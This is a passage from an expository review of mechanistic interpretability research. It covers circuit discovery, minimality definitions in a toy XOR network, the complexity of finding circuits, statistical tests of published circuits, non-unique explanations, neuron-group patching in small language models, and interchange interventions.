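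They searched with EAP-IG, Hanna and colleagues' variant of EAP, which averages gradients at several points between the corrupted and the clean input. Bayat Makou and colleagues note that it generally performs best among automated methods on the MIB benchmark. Averaging should help with OR gates. In the six-edge circuit, the gate is flat only on the half of that range nearer the clean input, so each OR edge would get an estimate of 0.5 instead of 0.

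### Overdetermination and preemption

A search that discards every edge with no individual effect assumes that a cause must make a difference. Philosophers have long debated this assumption. In David Lewis's 1973 theory, an event E depends on an event C if E would occur with C but not without it. Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that interpretability research takes this theory for granted and so inherits its problems. Lewis held that dependence is enough for causation but not required, because a chain of dependent events can also link a cause to its effect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, doubts about one class of cases later led him to revise the theory fairly radically.

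The standard example, from the philosopher Ned Hall, has two children, Suzy and Billy, throwing rocks at a bottle. If both rocks strike at once, either alone would have broken the bottle. This is overdetermination, and someone who tested the throws by removing one at a time would conclude that neither rock broke the bottle. If Suzy's rock arrives first, her throw preempts Billy's. The bottle would still have broken without her throw, but only because Billy's rock would then have hit it.

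Mueller classifies backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption. Researchers can find backups by removing the known heads first, as in conditional co-ablation. Overdetermination is harder to detect because removing components one at a time doesn't reveal a first one to start from. GPT-2 small has about 528 million pairs of edges, so even testing every pair is impractical.

When Mueller wrote in 2024, nobody had shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. He thought parallel causes would usually add up, so that each had a measurable effect of its own. The OR edges that Chen and colleagues found may be an example of simultaneous overdetermination. Removing one edge changes only what the receiving component reads, so the component at the start of the other edge keeps the same output. If the receiver then has almost the same effect as before, it probably had enough input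 from the other edge all along. This evidence is indirect because Chen and colleagues measured the final output, and later components may have compensated for part of the removed edge's effect.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition that handles both cases. As described in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014), it requires that the cause and effect both occurred, and that changing the cause would prevent the effect while certain other variables are held fixed. Under the original definition, one can show that Suzy's throw was a cause by supposing that Billy does not throw. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) introduced a stricter version, which holds other variables fixed only at the values they actually had.

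*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) contains a variant of the story with the structure of a backup head. Billy throws only if Suzy does not:

- BT = 1 − ST (Billy throws exactly when Suzy does not)
- BS = ST OR BT (the bottle breaks if either throws)

In the actual case, Suzy throws, so ST = 1, BT = 0 and BS = 1. If we set ST to 0, BT becomes 1 and the bottle still breaks. If we also hold BT at its actual value of 0, the bottle doesn't break, so Suzy's throw was a cause. The equivalent test in the IOI circuit was to remove the name movers while freezing the backups.

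The strict version treats overdetermination differently. If both rocks hit at once and Billy's throw is held at its actual value, the bottle breaks whatever Suzy does. The bottle stays intact only if both throws are changed, so the two throws together count as the cause. This matches the OR gate, where noising has an effect only when applied to both edges.

The definition also gives a reason to leave some components out of a circuit. In the preemption case, Billy's throw is not a cause because his rock never reached the bottle. Similarly, a backup head that contributes nothing on a normal run is not a cause of the model's answer, so a circuit meant to explain that answer can omit it. But anyone who wants to disable the behaviour still has to find the backup head. Explaining the answer and disabling the behaviour correspond to faithfulness and completeness respectively, and they can require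 different sets of edges even in the six-edge example.

Mueller argues against accepting a few missing components for the sake of a faster search, because the omissions may not be random. If networks encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, searches will consistently miss the more redundant kinds. He recommends keeping a component if removing it weakens the behaviour or if activating it produces the behaviour, the same logic as combining noising with denoising. He also recommends varied prompts, because different components can look interchangeable on a narrow set. For example, a detector for geographical terms and one for political terms may both raise the probability of country names. Chen and colleagues used three narrow tasks, so some of their OR gates may join components that would behave differently on more varied text.

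## What "minimal" can mean: a six-part Boolean example

Circuit searches drop duplicate paths because they reward small circuits, but "minimal" can mean at least four different things. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, illustrate the differences with a toy network of six parts. It takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1. Its output is the XOR of all six parts (written ⊕), which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1:

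- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂
- v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0

Two equal values cancel under XOR, so v₂ cancels v₃, v₄ cancels v₅, and the output is x₂. A circuit here is any subset of the parts, with the others set to 0. It is faithful if it outputs x₂ on all four inputs.

There are two ways to build a faithful circuit. One is to include v₁, along with both or neither of v₂ and v₃ and both or neither of v₄ and v₅. The other is to leave out v₁ and include exactly one part from each pair, since x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂. Each way gives four combinations, and v₆ can be in or out of any of them, so 16 of the 64 possible sets are faithful.

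### Four strengths of minimality

The weakest of the four definitions, quasi-minimality, comes from Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. The last column counts how many of the 16 faithful circuits meet each definition:

| Strength | Requirement | Example | Circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | removing at least one of its parts breaks it | all six parts | 16 |
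| Locally minimal | removing any single part breaks it | {v₁, v₂, v₃} | 8 |
| Subset-minimal | no smaller set of its own parts is faithful | {v₂, v₄} | 5 |
| Cardinally minimal | no faithful circuit in the whole network has fewer parts | {v₁} | 1 |

The examples are easy to check by hand:

- All six parts: removing v₁ changes the output to 0, so the circuit is quasi-minimal. Removing v₆ changes nothing, so it is not locally minimal.
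- {v₁, v₂, v₃}: removing v₁ leaves 0, and removing v₂ or v₃ leaves x₁ ⊕ x₂. Removing v₂ and v₃ together leaves v₁, which is faithful, so the circuit is not subset-minimal.
- {v₂, v₄}: v₂ alone gives x₁, v₄ alone gives x₁ ⊕ x₂, and the empty circuit gives 0. The circuit is subset-minimal, but {v₁} is smaller.
- {v₁}: only the empty circuit is smaller, and it is not faithful.

The circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅} is locally minimal, because removing any one of its five parts breaks it. Hadad and colleagues present it as only quasi-minimal, because v₂ to v₅ can be removed in matching pairs without breaking it.

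Five circuits are subset-minimal. One is {v₁}, so no larger circuit that includes v₁ can be minimal. Without v₁, a faithful circuit needs one part from each pair, which gives {v₂, v₄}, {v₂, v₅}, {v₃, v₄} and {v₃, v₅}. Because {v₁}, {v₂, v₄} and {v₃, v₅} have no part in common, three researchers could each find a perfectly faithful circuit with nothing to remove, and their circuits would not overlap at all. Deleting any of these three from the full network leaves a constant output of 0, because the other two cancel. Each would therefore pass the deletion test that Chen and colleagues use for completeness.

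Even a cardinally minimal circuit may not be unique. If the network had two more parts equal to x₂, they would cancel each other and leave the output unchanged, but there would then be three smallest circuits, each with one part.

The minimality test that Wang and colleagues used on the IOI circuit is weaker than local minimality, because it allows other parts to be removed first. A circuit that contains only two interchangeable spares passes their test, since each spare matters once the other is gone. That circuit is not even quasi-minimal, because removing either spare alone breaks nothing.

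### What greedy search guarantees

Hadad and colleagues analyse a greedy search like the one in ACDC, which tests each part once. In the toy network, the search removes only v₆, regardless of the order in which it tests the parts, and returns a five-part circuit although one part would be enough. Repeating the pass until no single part can be removed guarantees a locally minimal circuit, but the five-part circuit is already locally minimal.

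Binary search is faster but gives a weaker result. It first removes v₁, v₂ and v₃ together, and the output is 0. It then removes only v₁, gets 0 again and stops. After these two tests it returns all six parts and identifies v₁ as a part whose removal breaks the circuit. For a network of n parts, binary search needs about log₂ n tests, one greedy pass needs n, and repeated passes need up to about n²/2.

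Greedy search does better when faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Faithfulness is not monotonic in the toy network, where {v₁} is faithful, {v₁, v₂} is not, and {v₁, v₂, v₃} is faithful again. It is not monotonic for the IOI circuit either, because the 13-head version was more faithful than the 26-head version that contains it. With a tolerance of 0.2 in the logit difference, only the smaller circuit would count as faithful.

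If faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding parts never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful, a single greedy pass always ends with a subset-minimal circuit. The pass keeps a part p only if the circuit at that stage is unfaithful without it. Any subset of the final circuit that omits p lies inside that unfaithful circuit, so it must be unfaithful too.

The order of the tests still matters. Suppose a behaviour survives whenever part A is present or parts B and C are both present. A search that tests A first removes it and ends with {B, C}, which is subset-minimal but twice the size of {A}.

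Hadad and colleagues prove that faithfulness is monotonic under a strict enough test. The circuit has to match the model on a whole range of inputs, while the parts outside it take any values that inputs from the same or a wider range can produce. A part added to the circuit is fixed at one of the values it was already allowed to take, so the smaller circuit's test already covered every case in the larger circuit's test. The proof also requires that any mixture of values from different inputs could have come from a single input in the range.

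The toy network shows how demanding this last requirement is. Since v₂ and v₃ are always equal, no single input gives v₂ = 0 and v₃ = 1. If all the parts outside the circuit take their values from one other input, the same 16 circuits pass and faithfulness is still not monotonic. If each outside part can take its value from a different input, leaving out any of v₁ to v₅ can flip the output, so only circuits containing all five pass. Faithfulness is then monotonic and the minimal circuit is unique, but it has five parts, and {v₁} no longer counts as a circuit.

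### Blocking sets

Hadad and colleagues use blocking sets to find the smallest circuit. A blocking set is a group of parts that includes at least one part from every faithful circuit. In the example with A, B and C, the smallest blocking sets are {A, B} and {A, C}.

When faithfulness is monotonic, circuits and blocking sets determine each other. The smallest set that includes a member of every blocking set is a smallest faithful circuit. Here A belongs to both blocking sets, which gives {A}. Likewise, the smallest set that includes a member of every faithful circuit is a smallest blocking set. This leads to a search method:

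1. Remove single parts from the full model, then pairs, then triples, and record each group whose removal breaks it.
2. Find the smallest set that includes a member of every recorded group. This is a classic hard problem, but existing solvers often handle it quickly.
3. Test this set. If it is faithful, it is a smallest circuit. If not, its size is a lower limit on the size of any faithful circuit, and the search continues with larger groups.

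Anyone who wants to disable a behaviour permanently also needs a blocking set. Under monotonicity, any group whose removal breaks the full model is a blocking set. This isn't true in the toy network, where removing v₁ changes the output to 0 but leaves {v₂, v₄} in place, so deleting v₃ and v₅ as well would bring the behaviour back. A blocking set there needs at least three parts, such as {v₁, v₂, v₃}.

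### Certified circuits in image networks

Hadad and colleagues tested their methods on four small image networks with between 8 and 72 parts, where the parts were neurons or filters (pattern detectors applied across the image). They counted a circuit as robust if its output stayed within a fixed tolerance of the full model's for every small change to the pixels of its test images. To prove this for infinitely many images, they joined the circuit and the full model into one network with a shared input, then ran a verifier, a program that computes guaranteed limits on a network's output.

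They compared two greedy searches. One checked faithfulness only on the sample images, usually three per circuit, and the other required a proof at every step. Sizes and times are averages per circuit:

| Network | Sampled: parts | Sampled: robust | Sampled: time | Certified: parts | Certified: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| MNIST (digits) | 12.6 | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 15.8 | 612 s |
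| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet (runways) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 6.8 | 180 s |

The search guarantees that the certified circuits are all robust, and they have only about one to three more parts on average. But finding one took between 3 and 50 minutes instead of a fraction of a second.

The size of a certified circuit depends on how much the pixels may change. On MNIST, allowing changes five times as large increased the average size from 15.8 to 28.8 neurons, which is most of the network. None of the sampled circuits were robust to changes that large.

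The researchers also tested robustness to the choice of replacement values. They found circuits using zero or mean ablation, then let the parts outside each circuit take the values produced by any slightly altered version of the image. Only 33% to 63% of the circuits stayed within the tolerance. These figures exclude cases where the verifier ran out of time, including 31% of the CIFAR-10 cases. On MNIST, the circuits certified for this test had 17.0 neurons, compared with 20.0 for those found with zero ablation, probably because the outside parts still carry information from almost the same image, so the circuit has less to supply.

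For 50 MNIST images, Hadad and colleagues also used blocking sets of up to three neurons to calculate a lower limit on circuit size. Some circuits from the greedy search matched this limit. The limit is valid only if faithfulness is monotonic. The experiment used a wider range of inputs for replacement values than for the circuit itself, as the proof requires, but they do not report checking the requirement about mixtures. They also note that verifiers still have major difficulties with transformers, so this approach is not ready for circuits such as the one for IOI.

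### How hard the search is

Finding the smallest circuit is difficult even without a verifier. Adolfi and colleagues studied multi-layer perceptrons, the type of network used in a transformer's MLP blocks, with single neurons as parts. They call a circuit sufficient if it gives the same output as the model when all other neurons are set to zero. The difficulty depends on the question and on whether the answer must hold for one input or for all possible inputs:

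| Question | One input | All inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Find a sufficient circuit with at most u neurons | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Find a quasi-minimal sufficient circuit of any size | polynomial time | open |
| Find a subset-minimal sufficient circuit of any size | open | open |
| Find at most u neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find at most k neurons that include a member of every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
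| Decide whether the output survives removing any k neurons from a given group | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Count the sufficient circuits | #P-complete | #P-hard |

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no polynomial-time algorithm solves all cases of an NP-hard problem, and the same applies to the coNP and #P problems in the table. Proposed solutions to an NP-complete problem are still quick to check. For example, checking a proposed circuit for one input takes only one run. If the circuit must match the model on all inputs, checking it is hard too, which puts the problem in the more difficult class Σ₂ᵖ.

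Finding a small sufficient circuit remains hard even when the network has few layers, few inputs and outputs, and small weights, and the requested circuit is small, assuming that the complexity classes FPT and W[1] are different. Adolfi and colleagues also prove that, under standard assumptions, fast algorithms cannot guarantee a circuit close to the smallest size. The question about removing any k neurons is easier if the given group is small, because the number of combinations depends on the size of that group and not on the whole network.

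These are worst-case results, so they show that some networks are hard to analyse, not that every trained network is. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easier, but think the experimental evidence so far suggests otherwise. They consider ACDC unlikely to solve the hard problems because it runs in polynomial time. It is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which can reproduce the model's behaviour and still contain many removable parts.

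### Testing published circuits

In 2024, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, applied statistical tests to six circuits that other researchers had proposed or built. Two came from transformers compiled from known programs. The other four came from trained models: the IOI and greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small, and an induction circuit and a circuit for completing Python documentation in much smaller models. They tested three properties:

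- Equivalence tests whether the circuit preserves the mechanism. The circuit and the full model should each score higher on about half the prompts, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points.
- Independence tests whether the mechanism is confined to the circuit. Once the circuit is removed, the remaining network's scores should be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
- Minimality tests for unnecessary edges. The researchers added random paths to the circuit and measured the effect of removing one of the added edges. Each edge of the original circuit should matter more than 90% of these random ones.

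| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Python documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |

The equivalence test counts how often the circuit beats the model and ignores by how much. A circuit that always scored slightly below the model would therefore fail, while one with large errors in both directions could pass. Passing the equivalence or independence test is weaker evidence than failing it, since a pass means only that the test detected no problem. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often these tests miss a real problem.

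The IOI and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. For each of the four circuits from trained models, removing the circuit also did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the network.

With resample ablation, removing the circuit for IOI or greater-than did more damage than removing every edge in the model. This did not happen with zero ablation. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found the same pattern when they removed whole heads in the IOI task. The damage from removing a circuit is therefore a poor measure of how much of the mechanism the circuit contains.

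Shi and colleagues also tested how many edges they could remove from the circuits, starting with the edges that had the smallest individual effects. They could remove about half the edges of the greater-than circuit and about 20% of those in the IOI circuit without reducing faithfulness. The IOI circuit's faithfulness rose and fell as they removed edges, which they attribute to complex mechanisms such as the negative name movers.

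Passing the minimality test does not guarantee that every edge is needed. Some removable edges in the Python documentation circuit passed because the random edges had almost no effect, so even a tiny effect was enough. The test removes one edge at a time, like the check for local minimality, so it can miss groups of edges that cancel each other, such as v₂ and v₃ in the toy network.

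## Counting every explanation: tiny networks and groups of twelve neurons

Anyone can check all 64 possible circuits in Hadad and colleagues' toy network by hand. A computer can check every possible circuit in a small trained network, or every combination of a few neurons in a language model. Exhaustive tests like these settle whether a better search might have found a single best circuit, a question that most reports of rival circuits leave open.

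In 2025, Maxime Méloux and co-workers used exhaustive search to test whether the usual criteria of mechanistic interpretability ever single out one explanation. They took the idea of identifiability from statistics, where a quantity is identifiable if enough data would determine its value. If y = a·b·x, for example, measurements of x and y determine the product ab, but no amount of data determines a and b separately, because a = 2 and b = 3 fit exactly as well as a = 3 and b = 2. Similarly, an explanation of a network is identifiable if the accepted tests rule out every other candidate.

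### Four searches in one XOR network

Méloux and co-workers trained very small multi-layer perceptrons on Boolean functions such as XOR. They then followed the two strategies that interpretability researchers generally use:

- Where-then-what: find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour, then work out what its neurons compute.
- What-then-where: write down an algorithm that could solve the task, then look for the neurons that carry out its steps.

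Each strategy involves two searches, and each search could in principle end with a single result. None did:

| Search | Question | Result for one XOR network |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits | Which parts of the network compute XOR perfectly on their own? | 85 |
| Interpretations | Which logic gates can the neurons of one circuit stand for? | about 536 per circuit, on average |
| Algorithms | Which candidate algorithms match the network's internal values? | several |
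| Mappings | Which groups of neurons can hold an algorithm's steps? | 159 minimal mappings |

Combining the first two rows gives more than 45,000 explanations, each consisting of a circuit and an interpretation of it, for a network whose entire behaviour fits in a four-row table.

### How one circuit can carry several readings

The six-part network already showed how several circuits can compute the same function. It is less obvious how a single circuit can have hundreds of interpretations. A hand-built network with two hidden neurons shows where they come from:

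h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

output = h₁ − 2h₂

| x₁, x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

To read h₁ as a logic gate, a researcher must decide which of its three values count as "true". If 1 and 2 both count, h₁ is an OR gate. If only 2 counts, h₁ is an AND gate, but h₂ is also an AND gate, and no gate could compute XOR from two identical bits. So h₁ must be OR and h₂ must be AND, and the output is "h₁ and not h₂".

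Two choices remain. First, the network doesn't determine whether a larger value means "true" or "false", so h₁ could equally be NOR, and h₂ could be NAND, provided the output gate changes to match. This gives four combinations of labels. Second, more than one output gate fits, because h₁ is never false while h₂ is true. With the original labels, "h₁ and not h₂" and "h₁ XOR h₂" give the same answer on every input that can occur. The circuit therefore has eight readings, or two if larger values must always mean "true". In bigger circuits, many neurons offer choices like these, so the number of readings multiplies.

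An interchange intervention, which replaces an internal value with the one it takes on another input, can rule out some of the readings. If the network runs on 0, 0 but h₂ is set to 1, its value on the input 1, 1, the output is −2. That counts as false with a cutoff halfway between 0 and 1. The reading "h₁ XOR h₂" fails because it predicts true. The reading "h₁ and not h₂" correctly predicts the result of this swap and every other one.

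An algorithm with only one step, "check whether the inputs differ", also passes using the same two neurons. If this step is assigned to h₁ and h₂ together, swapping in both values from another input always produces the right output for that other input. If the network had another hidden layer that passed the result along, the step could be assigned there instead, so one algorithm would have two mappings. The 159 mappings in the XOR network are minimal, so none of them is a smaller mapping with extra neurons added. Researchers also use interchange interventions to look for algorithms in large language models, where nobody can try every mapping.

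### What makes the number grow or shrink

The number of circuit-based explanations rises steeply with the size of the network. When Méloux and co-workers widened the hidden layers, the median went from 38 at the smallest width to about 910,000 at the largest. Some increase was inevitable, because each extra neuron doubles the number of subsets that could be a circuit, but a very large number of the extra subsets computed the function perfectly.

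Training one network on several tasks at once instead reduced the number of explanations, probably because the tasks compete for the same neurons and leave less spare capacity. This competition does not seem to be enough to make circuits unique in language models, even though they learn an enormous range of tasks, since Chen and colleagues found interchangeable edges in GPT-2 small. Networks trained on more ordinary tasks than Boolean logic can also have many explanations. Méloux and co-workers found 3,209 valid circuits in a network trained on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits.

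Choosing the sparsest explanation, the one with the fewest parts, can still leave ties, as it did in the six-part network with extra copies of the right answer. Sparsity also does not help choose between interpretations of the same circuit, such as the eight readings of the network above, which all involve the same neurons. Even a unique smallest circuit may leave out parts that can support the behaviour, as the 13-head IOI circuit did. Méloux and co-workers accept that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation.

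Could a different way of training produce networks with only one? *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* (2026) takes up this question, again using small multi-layer perceptrons and Boolean tasks. The researchers varied the design and training of the networks and looked for conditions under which several equivalent circuits appear:

- Methods that encourage sparsity were only weakly related to uniqueness. One was L1 regularisation, which penalises the network for the total size of its weights and so pushes many of them to zero. Another was orthogonalisation, which pushes sets of weights to point in unrelated directions.
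- Larger hidden layers led to significantly more equivalent circuits.
- The complexity of the task was a strong predictor of non-uniqueness. When the task became simpler, networks collapsed to one causal pathway, but their circuits became increasingly redundant.

The result for width agrees with Méloux and co-workers. The result for complexity is harder to compare, because making a function more complex is different from adding more functions. The two studies show the same trend for circuits, since networks with less to compute have more redundant ones. They seem to disagree about causal pathways, because the networks with the simplest tasks had only one.

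A large number of faithful circuits can come from many mechanisms, or from one mechanism surrounded by neurons that do nothing. In the six-part network, the idle part v₆ alone doubles the count from 8 to 16. Ten such parts would multiply the total by 1,024 without adding any new way to compute the answer. The weak effect of sparsity penalties is more discouraging, since one might have expected them to remove idle parts.

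### The Lion King neurons

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers often claim that a particular group of neurons is responsible for an answer, and this smaller claim can be tested exhaustively. Interest in such groups grew during 2026, as several researchers argued that single neurons are easier to interpret than the field had believed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the features found by sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks trained to split activations into simpler pieces. On questions that go from a city to its state to the state's capital, the paper identified small sets of neurons that encode the intermediate step and could be adjusted to change the answer.

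Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), goes further and argues that researchers can now understand most neurons in even very large models. Cammarata, who also co-wrote *Zoom In*, works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and presents the essay as a working hypothesis. One demonstration gives Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters, a riddle about *The Lion King* whose answer is "Scar". Removing 18 "Lion King" neurons makes the model answer "Simba" instead and lowers the probability of "Scar" to 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers leaves it at 0.91.

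The random neurons show that the chosen group matters, but not whether 17 or four of its neurons would have been enough, or whether a different four would have worked as well. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, investigated these questions in four smaller models. Each group has 12 neurons and so 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all, whereas an 18-neuron group would have 262,144.

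To choose the 12 neurons for each question, Yavuz first estimated the effect of every neuron in the layers under study, using a gradient calculation similar to edge attribution patching. Yavuz then measured the actual effect of changing individual neurons and kept the six with the strongest measured effects, plus the next six by estimated effect, so that a neuron with little effect of its own could still be included. All interventions changed neurons only at the last token of the prompt.

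### A group that passes the usual checks

In the first experiment, Yavuz gave Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two options such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". He measured the margin, which is the correct letter's logit minus the other letter's, and selected the neurons that lowered it most when set to zero.

By the usual standards, the group looked like a real finding. Setting its 12 neurons to zero lowered the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons barely changed it. The sum of the neurons' individual effects predicted the effects of subsets with an R² of 0.99, and no pair interacted noticeably. Subsets that had large effects on one wording of a question also had large effects on other wordings. Zeroing the group also lowered the margin by 24% on ten questions that had not been used to choose it.

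Yavuz then replaced the neurons' values with values from other capital questions instead of zeros:

| Replacement for the 12 neurons | Drop in margin |
|---|---|
| Zeros | 27% |
| Values from a question with the same correct letter | 0% |
| Values from a question with the other correct letter | −1% |
| Average value over other capital questions | 0% |

The effect vanished because the neurons barely change from question to question. Their values were typically about 2.5 in size and differed from their average by only about 0.12. Setting them to zero therefore took them far outside their normal range and removed a nearly constant signal that the model relies on. The same neuron was the strongest in all ten questions, even after Yavuz swapped the order of the options, so the signal does not simply favour A or B. It may help the model express a preference that other neurons have computed, though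 Yavuz did not test this.

Miller and colleagues had seen the same disagreement between zeroing and resampling in a compiled transformer. Here it occurs in a trained language model, for a group of neurons that had already passed tests against random neurons, for additivity and on new questions. None of these tests shows whether a group carries information about Paris. However, the ten questions share a format and a subject, so the neurons might have varied more across a wider range of prompts.

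This group was not unique either. In eight of the ten questions, Yavuz found two subsets with no neuron in common that each produced at least half of the group's full effect. That is nearly unavoidable when effects add up and several neurons contribute, and it shows that the number of alternatives depends on the threshold. Yavuz had first planned to count subsets that removed half of the margin, but none of the 4,096 did.

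### Changing "Scar" to "Simba"

For the second experiment, Yavuz wrote 20 questions that require two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The first step leads to a "bridge", Simba, and the second to the answer, Scar. Other questions go from the Eiffel Tower to France to Paris, or from the *Mona Lisa* to Leonardo to Italy. Three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters could each answer almost all of the single steps but only 11 or 12 of the 20 combined questions. When they failed, they typically gave the bridge as the answer. For each model, Yavuz kept the 10 or 11 questions where it got both steps and the combined question right by a clear enough margin.

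Yavuz patched the 12 selected neurons instead of removing them. While the model processed the combined question, Yavuz gave these neurons the values they take on "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", where the right answer is Simba. The margin now compares the scores of the answer and the bridge, and the answer flips when the bridge scores higher.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
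|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Answer flips when all 12 neurons are patched | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Reply begins with the bridge | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Smallest set that flips the answer: range | 1 to 6 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
| Smallest set that flips the answer: median | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Smallest set for the *Lion King* question | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Questions with two separate sets that each flip it | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

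Patching 12 random neurons never flipped an answer. The groups were also specific to their questions. Patching the same neurons on a different question, with values from that question's own first step, lowered the margin by a median of 9% to 18%, compared with 152% to 189% on the question Yavuz had chosen them for.

However, the patch both raises the logit of the bridge, by a median of 4.1, and lowers the logit of the answer, by 3.7. Some of the group's effect is ordinary disruption rather than information about the bridge. When Yavuz copied in values from an unrelated combined question, which contains nothing about Simba, the margin still fell by 85% to 92%. A reply that begins with the bridge may still include the right answer. When asked which country the Beatles' home city is in, the patched Qwen model replied "Liverpool, England".

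The full group flipped the answer in 28 cases. A single neuron was enough in 8 of them, and the largest set that any question required had eight neurons. The table gives the sizes of the smallest flipping sets, but Yavuz also listed all the subset-minimal ones, which are flipping sets that contain no smaller flipping set. An earlier version of the analysis tested only for local minimality, by removing one neuron at a time, and Yavuz corrected it.

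### When two separate sets are enough

In 17 of the 28 cases, the group contained two minimal sets with no neuron in common. This looks like the duplicate paths in an OR gate, but a simpler explanation is available. Imagine six neurons that each shift the margin towards the bridge by 1.1 logits, with effects that add up:

- If the answer leads by 3 logits, any three neurons flip it. The first three and the last three are then separate sets that are each sufficient.
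- If the answer leads by 4 logits, it takes four neurons. Any two sets of four chosen from six neurons must share at least two of them, so no separate alternative exists.

The neurons are the same in both cases, and none duplicates another or takes over when another is missing. Whether the group looks unique depends only on how far the model was from changing its answer.

Yavuz's measurements fit this picture fairly well. The effect of a subset was close to proportional to the sum of its neurons' individual effects, with an R² between 0.84 and 0.90, but was about a fifth smaller than that sum. Only 22 of 2,112 pairs of neurons interacted by more than the threshold, though rounding in the calculations could have hidden small interactions. For the *Lion King* question, the effect also grew smoothly as Yavuz patched more neurons.

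Questions the model answered less confidently also tended to have more alternatives. When the answer's initial lead over the bridge was less than 4 logits, 13 of 15 questions had two separate flipping sets. With a lead of 4 or more, only 4 of 13 did. Yavuz labels this result exploratory. The cutoff of 4 came from looking at the Qwen data, and the questions with large leads also differ in other ways. Still, confidence may explain part of the difference between models. On the seven questions that all three models could answer, Qwen had the largest leads and had separate sets for only one question, compared with four for Llama and five for Gemma.

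Some of these counts are fragile. When Yavuz stopped counting an exact tie between answer and bridge as a flip, the Qwen figure fell from 4 of 10 to 3 of 10. Yavuz also identified the separate sets only by comparing logits. Yavuz checked Qwen's actual replies for four of the sets for the *Lion King* question. All four produced "Simba", and these four sets have two neurons in common.

Each group included only 12 of the thousands of neurons in the model. The 17 cases are therefore a lower limit on how often separate sets exist, because even when all flipping sets within a group overlap, a separate set could exist outside it. The selection also favoured neurons with individual effects, so it may have missed neurons that matter only in combination, such as the dormant backups in the IOI circuit. That bias would make the groups look more additive than the models are.

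The study is also small, with a single author and models of at most 1.7 billion parameters, and Yavuz did not test the 18 neurons in the Goodfire demonstration. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons rather than a handful, though most of those neurons represent something related to the fact. Their examples come from a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It was easier to make the models get Yavuz's questions wrong, because they already tended to answer with the bridge and the patch pushed them towards that mistake.

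## Finding a variable inside the activations

Yavuz began with a group of neurons and then worked out what they did. The what-then-where strategy instead starts with an algorithm and then looks for the activations that hold its variables. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and co-workers exhaustively searched an XOR network and found 159 minimal mappings. In larger networks, researchers use training to find a good mapping. This search can appear to succeed even when the network never uses the variable.

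### Swapping one step of an algorithm

This strategy is based on causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing one of the algorithm's variables always has the same effect on the answer as changing the matching activations in the network. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a hierarchical equality task. The input is four objects, w, x, y and z, and the answer is true if w matches x and y matches z, or if neither pair matches. For example, the answer is true for (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) and false for (A, B, C, C).

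A natural algorithm works out "w equals x" and "y equals z", then compares the two results. To test whether some activations hold "w equals x", a researcher makes the same swap in the algorithm and in the network:

1. Run the algorithm on a base input, (A, B, C, D). Neither pair matches, so the answer is true.
2. Replace "w equals x" with its value on a source input, (A, A, B, B), where the first pair does match. The algorithm now answers false.
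3. Run the network on the base input, but give the chosen activations the values they take on the source input. The network agrees with the algorithm if it also answers false.

Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. Guessing would score 50% on this task.

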